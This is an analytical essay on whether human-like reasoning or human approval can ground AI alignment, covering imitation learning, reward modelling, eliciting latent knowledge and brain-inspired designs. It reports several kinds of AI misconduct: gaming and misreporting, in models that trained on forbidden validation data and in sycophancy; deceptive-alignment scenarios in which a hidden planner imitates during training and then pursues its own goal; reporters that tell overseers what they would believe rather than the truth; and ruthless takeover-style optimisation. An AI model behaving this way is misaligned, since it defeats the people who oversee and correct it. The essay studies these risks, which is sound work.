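# Human-like reasoning and human approval as a basis for AI alignment

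## The question and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what the people who build and use them intend. A navigation program is slightly misaligned if it finds the shortest route when its user wanted the safest one. Nobody can write down in advance everything that people want, so most plans for aligning AI use human judgement, for example by having people rate a system's answers or approve its plans before it acts. Some plans base most of their case for safety on human-like reasoning or human approval. In the first approach, the system reasons as people do, and its designers expect this resemblance to keep it close to human aims. In the second, the system gains only the abilities that people approve, and its designers expect these approvals to keep it aligned as it grows more powerful.

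In a 2025 online exchange among people working on alignment, one participant asked two questions about plans that rely on human-like reasoning and human approval. The first was how anyone could define "humanlike reasoning" other than by pointing at a trusted model that somehow imitates human judgement. The second was why a gain in capability should leave a system aligned just because humans approved it, or in other words, what makes human judgement good. The participant did not predict that the plans would fail, but worried that hardly anyone understands their central assumption in theory. A theoretical argument would have to explain why a method should work, as well as observe that it has worked so far.

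One respondent had co-written *MONA* (2025), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, which proposes rewarding an AI system's steps by an overseer's forecast of their usefulness instead of by their observed consequences. This respondent argued that a person is, in an informal sense, trivially aligned with themselves, so the more closely a system's behaviour resembles a particular person's, the more aligned it is with that person. They conceded that this line of work starts by assuming a fairly humanlike language model. Another participant objected that humans are not aligned by default, citing psychopaths, who also reason as humans do. On this view, copying human thinking gives a system abilities that somebody still has to direct at a good end.

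The answer and the objection can both be true. A perfect copy of a person would share that person's aims on the day of copying, but those aims might not be good, and the copy might not keep them after a large increase in its powers. A plan that relies on human-like reasoning or human approval therefore needs separate answers to whether an AI shares human aims, whether those aims are good, and whether it would keep them as it became more powerful.

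"Human-like" can describe the answers a system gives or the process that produces them. A child and a pocket calculator both give 12 for 7 plus 5, but only the child gets there in anything like the way an adult does. Some researchers think that certain processes are inherently easier to align. The term can also describe the answers people would give if they had more time and made fewer mistakes. These three senses lead to the same answer on easy sums, but they can lead to very different answers on a problem that people usually get wrong.

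*What makes human judgement good?* A doctor's judgement about the right dose of a drug is good when it fits the facts about the drug. When a patient chooses between a longer life and a less painful one, the right choice depends largely on what the patient wants. People approve or disapprove of AI systems' actions based on both their factual beliefs and their wishes, often at once, and it is hard for an observer to tell a factual mistake from an unusual wish.

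*Does approval at each step preserve alignment?* A capability gain is any change that lets a system do more than before, such as further training, added tools or a redesign. Suppose a system starts out aligned and people approve every capability gain it receives. To conclude that it ends up aligned, we must also assume that an approved change never, or only very rarely, turns an aligned system into a misaligned one. This assumption is easy to overlook because each approval seems reasonable at the time.

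### Training on reward and on approval

An overseer is the person, group or model whose judgement trains or directs an AI system. Approval is an overseer's judgement that an action or plan is good. The important case is approval given before anyone has seen the results.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts so that it more often does the things that bring high rewards. A chess program might receive 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Training does not favour the next reward alone. In the standard form the system learns to maximise the expected value of

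r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the step after it, and γ a discount factor, usually a little below 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that lies two steps away counts for 8.1 now, so the system will learn to pass up an immediate 8 in order to get it. Sums like this one are the source of long strategies, including strategies whose early moves make no sense to an observer.

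Farquhar and colleagues place tasks on a scale by how easy it is to state the reward. Chess is at the easy end. Winning is still fairly well defined in the computer game StarCraft, but the designer of a StarCraft program may tacitly assume a limit on how many actions a player can take per minute. For open conversation or general computer use, it is hard to write any rule that rewards what the designer actually wants.

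Reinforcement learning from human feedback replaces the missing rule with people's opinions. Raters usually read two answers to the same request, such as two summaries of a news article, and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which answer a rater would prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. The system therefore trains on an estimate of human approval, which is itself an estimate of quality, and either estimate can be wrong. One known result is sycophancy, where a system rewarded for pleasing raters tells users what they want to hear.

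Sycophancy is a mild form of reward hacking, which Farquhar and colleagues define as earning a high reward in a way that the system's designer would not want if they understood it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well AI models choose machine-learning experiments and interpret the results, provides a plainer example. Each task came with a validation set, which is data for scoring attempts along the way, and the rules forbade training on it, much as a school forbids pupils to practise on the exam paper. Some models trained on it anyway, and this was the most common violation found, accounting for a third of the submissions ruled invalid. The test's designers could catch it because the rule was explicit and an AI auditor read the complete record of every run, with people confirming whatever it flagged. The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from four of the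 leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

Under that definition, reward hacking is behaviour that the designer would reject *if they understood it*, so the designer's actual approval cannot be the test of whether it has happened. The test is a judgement the designer has not made and may be unable to make. The system therefore trains on imperfect human judgement, while an improved form of that judgement is the standard that shows the training signal to be imperfect. Anyone who wants to use approval for alignment has to address how much the two judgements differ.

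### Why pressure makes approval worse

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. Goodhart's law, in its general form, is that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target. For example, a school judged only by exam results can raise them by teaching only what is on the exam.

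Simple arithmetic shows part of the reason. Let V be how good an answer really is, let E be the error in the overseer's opinion of it, and let the score be V + E. If V and E are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance, then an answer with a score of 4 has an expected true value of only 2, and the other 2 points are expected to be error. Choosing the highest-scoring answers therefore favors both good answers and errors that raise the score, and the gap between score and value widens as selection gets stricter. In this simple case, the chosen answers still keep improving. They may stop improving when very large errors are more common than very good answers, because the highest scores then come mostly from error. Farquhar and colleagues make the corresponding point about training, that when what designers reward differs from what they want, the policies that collect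 the most reward will tend to miss what was wanted, and more so as the learning method improves.

Distribution shift is a separate problem, though it often occurs at the same time. It is a change from the kinds of cases a system or person learned from to kinds they have not met. An image classifier trained on daytime photographs may misread the same street at night. Distribution shift affects people too. In the second game of the Go program AlphaGo's match against the grandmaster Lee Sedol, the program's 37th move looked like a blunder and baffled top players, who came to see it as brilliant after the game. An overseer who had to approve each move would probably have rejected it.

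The story of Move 37, usually told to show how good machines have become, depends on the rules of Go settling who has won. Without such rules, Farquhar and colleagues point out, an incomprehensible strategy with a high reward may be an excellent one that no human ever discovered, or a bad one in an unfamiliar situation where the reward no longer reflects what anyone wanted. They add that we cannot in general assume people will be able to tell which it is, or even notice that there is a question.

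Approval is a reliable signal if overseers give it to good actions and withhold it from bad ones often enough to train on, even when the system is being optimised to win it. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose a system can produce 1,000 candidate solutions to a hard problem, of which 10 are right. The overseer approves all 10, but also approves 20 of the 990 wrong ones because they look right. The overseer has judged 98 per cent of the candidates correctly, yet two thirds of the approved solutions are wrong. A system trained on this approval will learn to produce whichever kind of approved solution is easier to produce, whether right or wrong.

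"Often enough" leaves room for mistakes. If raters sometimes press the wrong button at random, the system has no pattern to exploit, and the mistakes largely average out over many examples. Errors that follow a pattern are much more dangerous. If raters favour answers in a confident tone, the system can learn to use that tone. So to judge whether people's approval is reliable in the sense that training requires, we need to know which cases they get wrong and whether a system could learn to produce more of them, as well as how often they are right.

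### Why the question presses now

Human approval is unnecessary in fields that have a better test, and formal mathematics is the clearest example. When a proof is written in the language Lean, a program can check every step against fixed rules. The commentator thezvi reports in *AI #196* that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean before Anthropic used its model Claude to cut it to 76,000. No one could have read the long version carefully, but its validity didn't depend on that. People still have to judge whether the formal statement expresses the theorem they had in mind, but that statement is far shorter than the proof.

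Most work has no such checker. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent speed-up in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where correctness is easy to verify automatically, and cautioned that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up in the same way. For a legal strategy or a reform of a school's teaching, the opinion of informed people is usually the best test until the results come in, and sometimes afterwards too.

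Choosing scientific experiments falls between these cases. The results can be scored, but someone must first decide which experiment deserves the time and money, and that decision is very like an approval. In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, 24 human experts and 20 AI models made such decisions on eight machine-learning tasks. Each directed the same AI programmer, which wrote and ran the experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached scores comparable to the best expert attempt on each task with 2.3 times less computing. The estimate is very uncertain (the 95 per cent interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37), and the designers deliberately chose tasks that were easy to verify and gave quick feedback. If the result holds up, an expert's veto over this model's choice of experiments might well make the research less efficient. The expert could not justify the veto by superior skill at picking experiments,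 but might have other grounds, such as safety.

Models seem to be behind on tasks where people have to judge the work directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence on this for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a digest of press coverage, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The gap is narrowing, at least on evaluation design, where models rose on METR's scale from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year, with the release of newer models such as Opus 5.5.

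So it has not been established that models have overtaken skilled people on work that people must judge, and it would be hard to find out if they had. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to compare proposals for AI safety research and discuss their disagreements, then kept only the comparisons on which the researchers reported strong confidence. Even after this filtering, they estimate that human researchers agree with the resulting labels 77 per cent of the time. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. With 92 pairs of proposals, the sampling error on the model's score is about five percentage points. Its advantage over guessing is therefore modest, and its lower score suggests that it judges research proposals worse than the researchers do. But the score measures agreement with people, because there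 is no other standard for the tasks that are hardest to verify. A model with better judgement than the researchers would therefore be marked wrong whenever it was right and they were not.

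## Human-like as whatever a trusted imitator does

Baig and colleagues scored a model's judgement of research proposals by how often it agreed with researchers. The simplest definition of human-like reasoning relies only on this kind of agreement. Given a person, a set of inputs (questions to answer, plans to approve, situations to act in) and a margin of error, a system is human-like if its output on every input matches what the person would have produced, within that margin.

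The same person may answer a question differently on Monday and on Friday, so an exact version has to compare probabilities. Let H(a | x) be the probability that the person responds to input x with output a, and let M(a | x) be the system's probability of doing so. The system is human-like over a set of inputs X, to within ε, if

d(M(· | x), H(· | x)) ≤ ε for every x in X

where d is some measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. The formula contains nothing about how the system arrives at its outputs. A trusted imitator is a model that people assume to meet this condition and use in place of the person.

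Developers usually build an imitator through imitation learning, in which they record what people did in many situations and train a model to predict it. Language models start out this way, learning to predict the next word in human-written text. Nobody can check that the imitator matches people on every input, so developers measure its average error on a sample of recorded cases.

### Why a closer copy might be better aligned

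Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, wrote that an agent which imitates aligned human behaviour well enough should be aligned too. That takes for granted that the behaviour was aligned to begin with. The self-alignment argument tries to avoid the assumption by copying the very person whose aims the system should serve:

1. A person's choices serve that person's own aims, about as well as the person can manage.
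2. A faithful imitator makes the choices that the person would make.
3. So a faithful imitator serves the person's aims about as well as the person does.

*Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* (Wyeth, 2025) adds a reason to prefer imitation to other methods. Any AI aligned with someone needs a detailed model of what that person wants, and it also needs to care about what the model contains. Wyeth thinks getting an AI to care in this way is surprisingly hard to do exactly right. An imitator doesn't need this as a separate part, because running a model of a person already means acting on that person's values. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (Wyeth, 2025) offers an existence proof. A scanned copy of a human brain, run at higher speed, would be more capable than the original, and for at least some people it would remain very nearly aligned with them.

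Many human aims refer to the person who has them, which is a problem for the first step. If someone who wants to keep their own house is copied exactly, both the original and the copy will want the house. Wyeth accepts much of this, granting that a copy forced to work constantly without reward might try to take over the original's life, and that even a well-treated copy would tend to diverge from the original over time. Wyeth is confident only that a typical copy would care at least a little about its original, and thinks that near-perfect alignment is possible for some people but not for others.

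Among imperfect copies of a person, the closer copy isn't always the better aligned one. The *MONA* co-author who called people trivially aligned with themselves concluded that more resemblance means more alignment. But suppose two systems imitate a bank clerk. One words every twentieth letter differently from the clerk. The other writes every letter exactly as the clerk would, but sends one transfer in a thousand to the wrong account. The second system has far fewer mismatches but is a much worse clerk. For resemblance to track alignment, the distance d would have to weight each mismatch by how much it matters to the person, and whoever chose those weights would already need to know what the person values.

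### The safety case for imitators

Cohen and Hutter argue more narrowly, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would accept extinction. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person. Training makes an imitator harder to distinguish from people, so better training should make such behaviour less likely. By contrast, developers train long-term planning agents with reinforcement learning to be as competent as possible, and Cohen and Hutter think these agents could well cause extinction.

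Most of the counterarguments Cohen and Hutter consider involve a hidden planner. Good prediction sometimes requires choosing what to think about, so training might produce a part of the network that pursues a goal of its own. In a version from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the goal is accurate prediction, and the planner realises it could predict better by controlling humanity and all its resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that the planner would first have to believe that its choices affect the outside world. In all its past experience, they have affected only the computation around it. The assumption that its influence ends there is simpler and fits that experience equally well.

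In another version, known as the deceptive alignment argument, the planner imitates people faithfully during training so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursues its own goal after release. Cohen and Hutter point out that the only useful thing such a planner would do during training is let the imitating part of the network go ahead, and a fixed "yes" would work just as well. Training should therefore reduce the planner to something that simple, or turn it into something that helps with prediction. They say this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built, and networks whose parts share parameters complicate it.

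I find it telling that Wyeth, whose plan draws on their conclusion, suspects that imitation with massive neural networks is *not* safe by default.

Developers train an imitator by scoring it on the probability it gave to what the person actually did, and working out the probabilities of everything a person might do can be harder than being that person. Yudkowsky compares the imitator to an alien actress, who has to be smarter than the human whose behaviour she predicts. If prediction takes more intelligence than the person has, the network may contain a process quite unlike the person's, and it may stop resembling the person in new situations. Wyeth suggests making prediction easier by supplying recordings of the person's brain activity, then supplying increasingly outdated recordings as training goes on.

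### Which person

Bengio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that language models imitate almost all sources of written text, not one person. Such a system could plan with broader knowledge than any single human has and carry out its plans faster and with better tools, so imitation does not keep it at a human level of ability. This weakens the half of Cohen and Hutter's argument that relies on people having failed to take over the world. People may have failed because they were unable to, and a system with the combined knowledge of millions of people has fewer such limits. The other half, that hardly anyone would accept extinction, holds up better because it doesn't depend on ability.

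The self-alignment argument suffers more, since it applies to one person at a time. A blend of several people can hold a set of opinions that none of them holds. Suppose three experts each recommend a drug only if they think it both safe and effective:

| | Is it safe? | Is it effective? | Should doctors use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | yes | yes | yes |
| Second expert | yes | no | no |
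| Third expert | no | yes | no |
| Commonest answer | yes | yes | no |

A system that learns the most common answer to each question will call the drug safe and effective but advise doctors not to use it. Each answer matches what most of the experts say, but no expert gives that combination of answers.

Developers can instead ask a model to predict one particular kind of person. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) presents this as a way past the main limit of imitation, where training doesn't push a pure imitator to become more capable than the people it copies. A predictor could describe what a person would write under conditions that have never occurred, and that person might be more capable than anyone in the training data. But because that person doesn't exist, nobody can check whether the prediction is accurate.

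### Over which inputs

Two systems can match the training cases perfectly and still act differently on new ones. Suppose an office manager pays invoices from known suppliers and refuses the rest. In the training records, every invoice from a known supplier happens to be for less than £1,000, and every other invoice is for more. System A learns to pay known suppliers, while System B learns to pay any invoice under £1,000.

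| Invoice | Manager | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: known supplier, £40 | pay | pay | pay |
| Training: known supplier, £300 | pay | pay | pay |
| Training: unknown supplier, £2,000 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Training: unknown supplier, £9,000 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| New: known supplier, £6,000 | pay | pay | refuse |
| New: unknown supplier, £50 | refuse | refuse | pay |

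Both systems have an error of zero on the training cases, and a fraudster who sends small invoices will get money out of only one of them. A preference for simple rules does not help here, because the two rules are about equally simple. More records would help, and one large invoice from a known supplier would expose System B. But no finite set of records rules out every alternative. If a person answers 1, 2 and 3 to the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the rule f(x) = x fits, and so does

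f(x) = x + k(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

for any value of k. At x = 4 the second rule gives 4 + 6k, which can be any number at all.

This matters for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when people cannot check. In the standard example, an AI guarding a diamond in a vault has learned to predict what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. A component called the reporter answers questions, such as whether the diamond is still there, and people train it on simple cases that they understand. Two possible reporters would give the same answers on every training case. The direct translator puts what the AI knows into human terms, while the human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera, the direct translator will answer that the diamond is gone,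 but the human simulator will answer that it is safe.

The human simulator imitates the person better than the direct translator does. It matches the person on all inputs, including those where the camera fools the person, while the direct translator matches only where the person is right. Choosing a reporter by the imitation definition would therefore select the human simulator, which is the wrong one.

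Turner (2022), in *ELK Proposal*, tried to use an imitator while avoiding this result. The AI would have to do part of its thinking inside a human simulation, which Turner assumed to be perfect. An encoder would turn the AI's knowledge into the simulated human's beliefs, the human would reason for a while, and a decoder would pass the conclusions back to help with the prediction. Turner hoped that the human's reasoning would be useful only if the encoder had translated honestly. Turner also randomized the timing of the hand-over, so that the encoder could not translate honestly while the AI was thinking and then switch to dishonesty when it was time to report.

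Evan Hubinger found a counterexample, which Turner accepted. The encoder could show the simulated human footage from imaginary extra cameras. In training, this footage would be accurate and help the human reason well. In other cases, a thief's trick could fool the imaginary cameras too, and the human would believe the diamond was safe while the AI knew it was gone. Turner thought it 90 per cent likely that every simple design has some counterexample of this kind. A more accurate imitator would not have fixed the proposal, which already assumed a perfect imitation of a human, because the simulated human reasoned from misleading evidence just as the real one would have.

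### To what error

An imitator that acts many times in a row changes its own inputs. If a self-driving car drifts slightly from the human driver's line, it reaches a position for which it has no human example, and it may drift further. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that such errors can compound severely even in systems whose own dynamics are stable. For some of these systems and some smoothly behaving experts, any smooth, deterministic imitator makes larger errors in use than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The theorem concerns control problems such as steering, and it shows that bad cases exist, not that they are typical. Still, a small ε on recorded cases guarantees little about a long run of actions.

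Tiny errors also matter when another system searches for them. Some designers would let a planner seek reward but penalise it for departing from an imitator's behaviour. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ P(a) ln(P(a) / M(a))

where P(a) is the planner's probability of taking action a and M(a) is the imitator's. Suppose the person would never take a certain action. If the imitator also gives it a probability of zero, the penalty for taking it is infinite. If the imitator gives it one chance in a million, a planner that takes it for certain pays only ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8, and a large enough reward will outweigh that. An error of one millionth has turned a prohibition into a price.

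Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a more cautious, "pessimistic" imitator could solve this problem. If the people it learned from never attempt some action, then penalising departures from the imitator could stop even a superhuman planner from attempting that action. Nobody yet knows how to build a good, practical approximation of this imitator, and the same penalty could hold back useful superhuman abilities. Their negative results about ordinary imitators concern an idealised reasoner, so it is uncertain how far they apply to real networks.

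### Whether an imitator can keep learning

People also change. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most current language models lack this ability, since they forget each conversation before the next. Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that training a model to imitate people will not give it this ability.

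Byrnes's example is a model trained to imitate another program as that program learns the video game Breakout over a million rounds of practice. The learner improves because an update rule keeps changing its weights, the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned. The imitator's own weights are frozen once its training ends, so to carry on as the learner would, it must reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only its temporary internal activity. Byrnes considers this impossible in practice, though an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do it by searching every possible learning algorithm for the right one. Byrnes thinks that language models can imitate a person, Joe, as he is today or as he would be after a month of studying a known branch of mathematics, but not the process by which he would spend years building a new field.

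Adding a learning algorithm that keeps updating the weights is the obvious remedy, but it would remove the safety argument, because Cohen and Hutter's case covers systems trained only to imitate. In discussion with Wyeth, Byrnes imagined a Pac-Man program that starts by copying players who are all kind to the ghosts, but soon stops being kind to them as it learns to maximise its score. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* cites recent research as a sign that learning through weight changes is closer than many assume, and warns that some alignment research depends on frozen weights.

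A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that a model can write notes to itself, which become part of its next input, and so build a long chain of reasoning without any change in its weights. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given a linear algebra textbook. He predicts that the model could not build on the subject, because its own notes would be as new to it as the textbook was, and it would understand them just as poorly. The commenter agreed that current models would fail but thought that larger ones, with more reinforcement learning, might succeed. Byrnes says nobody has run the experiment.

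Wyeth replies that a good enough imitation of a person must, by definition, learn as that person does, because people learn. Imitation would remain the only training objective, and the system would acquire the human way of learning through it, perhaps updating its own weights while it ran. Wyeth grants that this would take a strong continual-learning method to begin with, but sees no reason in principle why it couldn't work. If it did, the safety argument would still hold, because no second objective would have been added. So the two disagree mainly about feasibility, and neither has a demonstration.

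Even if Wyeth is right, the definition covers only a limited period. Wyeth concedes that it may be hard to imitate someone faithfully for a thousand years, and that it isn't clear what the right answer would be, since no human has lived that long. For inputs like these, H(a | x) has no settled value for the system to match.

### Why trust the original

Suppose a hospital solves all these problems and builds two imitators, one of a careful doctor and one of a careless doctor, each accurate to the same ε. They are equally human-like by the imitation definition. The hospital would use only the first, perhaps because the careful doctor's patients recover more often or because other doctors find her reasons convincing, but neither fact is part of the definition.

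The self-alignment argument gives the hospital a partial answer: copy someone whose aims it shares. But the careless doctor may want patients to recover just as much as the careful one does, and a faithful copy would reproduce the carelessness too. An accurate imitation doesn't show that the original person judges well, so an overseer who relies on a trusted imitator still needs some other reason to think so.

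## Human-like as a way of thinking

The imitation definition covers only what a system does, while other definitions are about how it thinks. A system could be human-like under these other definitions even if it gave answers that no person would give, as long as it reached them in the right way.

The participant in the online exchange who asked for a definition of human-like reasoning had a similar idea in mind. In most alignment plans, as the participant describes them, designers build a capable system and then work out how to aim it at a target, and nothing connects the capabilities to that particular target. The alternative is to find a method of reasoning or learning that is deeply connected to human aims, so that whatever makes a system more capable also makes it easier to align. The two kinds of plan differ in degree.

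One of the participant's unfinished ideas suggests what such a method might do. A system learning to walk in a simulation would keep a simple model of how far each movement should carry it. If a twitch moved the body several kilometres in a second, the system would detect, as part of understanding the task, that the benefit was far too large for the effort. It could then treat the result as a possible glitch in the simulation instead of repeating the reward hack.

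The general thesis rests on postulates that the participant finds plausible but doesn't try to prove: what people value depends on how they think about it, general intelligence has a fairly crisp core principle, and keeping the parts of a mind working towards the goals of the whole also takes some special principle. The participant guesses that these are all aspects of one principle, in which case nobody could build general intelligence without also finding what makes it alignable.

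The argument depends mostly on that guess, and the participant offers no further support for it. Intelligence could have a core principle unrelated to values, just as the principle that keeps an aircraft up is unrelated to where it goes. The link between valuing and thinking is easier to believe. To value fair trials, for example, someone needs ideas about evidence and hearing both sides, but a corrupt judge has those ideas too without valuing fair trials.

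### Caring about the thing itself

Turner's candidate for the special method starts from a fault in a common design, in which an actor proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the designers train the actor to pursue high scores. Suppose the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan will produce. If training works as intended, the actor pursues plans with high *estimates*. It can get a high estimate with a plan that produces many diamonds or with one that confuses the grader, and it has no reason to prefer the first.

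Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to do well at school. The first cares about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work, so he gains by fooling her. The second cares about working hard. On his way into school, he meets friends discussing a video game. He expects the conversation to leave him daydreaming through his maths class, so he finds an excuse to walk away. He makes a plan and prefers it to the alternative, but he never searches for the plan that he or anyone else would rate most highly.

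The difference grows with the size of the search. Suppose one plan in a million would fool the grader into giving it a higher score than any honest plan can get. If someone picks the best of five plans, the chance that the five include such a plan is about five in a million. A search through ten million plans will almost certainly find one, since the chance of missing them all is about 1 in 22,000, and will select it if it does. Turner was about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90 per cent confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor.

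Turner, then, wants to avoid creating a mind that plans *in order to* get a good evaluation. Developers can still reward a system during training. Rewarding it for touching a diamond changes how it thinks, and it may come to want diamonds without ever wanting rewards.

The child who values hard work can still make terrible mistakes. A correspondent suggested that the child might read some popular neuroscience, decide that brain surgery would make him more hard-working, and let a friend attempt it. Turner agreed but said this child would only make such an error by accident, while the other child searches for errors in his mother's judgement. Another reader objected that a system facing a new problem, with no behaviour to copy and no true reward to learn from, has to judge its plans by some learned evaluation. I think this objection limits Turner's account without refuting it. A child who considers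 millions of options will come across misleading ones even if he doesn't want to, but he can decide to stop looking.

### Generating thoughts and judging them

Byrnes looks for the method in the brain. *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, summarises Byrnes's picture of the brain as two interacting systems. The learning subsystem starts with little knowledge and learns from experience, like a neural network. The steering subsystem is mostly hardwired and supplies the goals and reward signals that shape this learning.

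In Byrnes's account, a thought generator in the learning subsystem produces a thought, such as a plan or a memory. Its options depend on what the person sees and already knows, so somebody at a desk in Boston can't think that they are scuba-diving off Madagascar. Hundreds or thousands of "thought assessors" then predict different signals from the steering subsystem. For the thought of going to the dentist, one might predict pain and another relief. The steering subsystem uses these predictions to encourage or discourage the thought.

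By this standard, a language model is not very human-like. Byrnes argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that language models get almost all their abilities from a kind of imitation that people and animals can't do. A model can output the next word it predicts, whereas a person who predicts what someone else will say has an expectation about sounds, and needs quite different signals to move their own larynx. One commenter pointed out that reinforcement learning now makes up a growing share of language models' training, which should make Byrnes less certain about where their abilities come from. If Byrnes is right, though, a trusted imitator could match a person's every answer while learning in a way that no person can.

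The participant objects to this account because nobody knows how to stop the thought generator from producing thoughts that merely fool the assessors. People fool themselves in this way too. In Turner's example, someone who wants a golden laptop dwells on how buying it will stimulate the economy and so help others, until their desire to help others also motivates the purchase. If human brains contain something like an actor and a grader, human thought at least partly resembles the design that Turner rejects.

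### Correcting the reasoning itself

In *Learning Normativity*, Abram Demski (2020) starts from the way children learn a language. They hear plenty of mistakes, nobody can give them a complete set of grammatical rules, and the adults who correct them are sometimes wrong. Nearly all children still learn to speak correctly. They learn from usage, rules and corrections without treating any of these as the final authority. A model trained only to predict text, by contrast, also learns to reproduce the mistakes in that text.

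Demski wants AI systems to learn norms in this way, so they must treat all feedback as open to doubt. A system should be able to work out that its overseer's feedback gets worse just before lunch, or that "weird" sometimes means "unusual" and sometimes "bad". It could also become better than its teachers, as some children do. People can recognise clearer arguments and more accurate facts than they can produce, so a system that learns as humans do isn't necessarily limited to human ability.

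The same doubt applies to the loss function, the formula that measures a system's errors in training. Designers who can't write down human values might have the system learn them. But then they have to specify what counts as learning values well, and that formula could be wrong too. If the system also learns the formula, the same problem arises one level up. Demski proposes letting the system learn at every level and apply what it learns at each level to the others.

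Demski uses a quantilizer as a building block. This system takes a range of behaviour that designers believe to be safe, ranks it by estimated value, and picks at random from the top fraction *q* instead of always choosing the best-scoring option. Any given action becomes at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the original range. If one safe-looking action in a million is catastrophic and *q* is 1 per cent, the risk rises to at most one in 10,000. The guarantee depends on how safe the original range is, so Demski would have the system learn that range, the values and *q* by the same process. This is a proof of concept, and Demski doesn't present it as finished.

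Overseers also need to correct how a system thinks, because bad reasoning can produce good answers. A system might give honest advice only because it has worked out that honesty is the best way to manipulate this particular overseer. The usual mathematics of learning handles such corrections badly. Suppose a system is considering three hypotheses about how to behave, and the overseer strikes out the first:

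| Hypothesis | Manipulates the overseer? | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.30 | 0 |
| B | yes | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| C | no | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The remaining probabilities have to add up to 1 again, so removing A raises the probability of B. A person told off for one manipulative idea would usually understand that the criticism applied to similar ideas too, and Demski wants a system that generalises in the same way.

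Designers could add a supervising component that learns which hypotheses to distrust. Demski objected in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021) that nobody could then correct the supervisor's own reasoning, which might be just as bad. A reader proposed a component that reads a log of all the system's thoughts, including its own, and changes any it finds wrong. Demski agreed that this might not take years to solve, but noted that the system's trust in a hypothesis could then depend on its trust in that same hypothesis. It was unclear how the system should update such beliefs on new evidence.

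For Demski, the least human-like learner is one with a fixed standard or supervisor that nobody can correct. A stubborn person who never accepts criticism of their thinking would therefore fail Demski's test, much as someone obsessed with getting good marks would fail Turner's. Both accounts describe a way of thinking that people are capable of at their best, so "human-like" is a slightly misleading name for it.

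### Why a psychopath is a problem

The commenter who brought up psychopaths in the online exchange suspected that they show what human cognition in general is like without the mechanisms that produce empathy. The commenter admitted that this is hard to establish, but the objection requires only that psychopaths exist.

A psychopath who loves money easily passes Turner's test, because he wants the money itself rather than a high opinion of his plans for getting it. He also has the learning subsystem that Byrnes describes. Demski's account handles this case better because its learner takes its norms from other people and accepts correction, but that learner would adopt bad norms from bad teachers.

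Byrnes argues against human-like learning more forcefully than most critics. An AI that could found companies or invent new sciences would need a way to find the very rare actions that succeed. Byrnes thinks it could either imitate people who had found them or search for actions that achieve its goals. Imitation can't take it far beyond what people have already done, and searching makes a system ruthless by default. A goal such as "it's good if the human is happy" turns into maximising the chance that the human is happy, perhaps by drugging them, and "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying". Byrnes thinks people are mostly not ruthless because evolution gave them social instincts as well as intelligence.

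The participant replied that a psychopath would be a good start. If researchers could reliably build an AI that cared about something selfish, such as fame or even paperclips, and knew why their method worked, they would have solved much of alignment. They would know how to give a system a goal and keep its parts working towards it. That seems right to me, but it gives up much of the original thesis, because a method that works equally well for paperclips has no special connection to human values.

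### Building in sympathy

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes writes that the programmers of a brain-like AI could choose any reward function they liked, and he considers this choice by far their most important means of aligning it. They could include a version of the drive that makes people feel good when their friends are happy and bad when their friends suffer, and leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or want to pick fights.

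Sympathy alone would be dangerous, because a powerful AI that wanted only to increase pleasure might keep everyone permanently on heroin. Byrnes would therefore add a drive for approval, which in people leads to pride in honesty and respect for norms. The AI would also have to feel sympathy for the right things. Otherwise, it might be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

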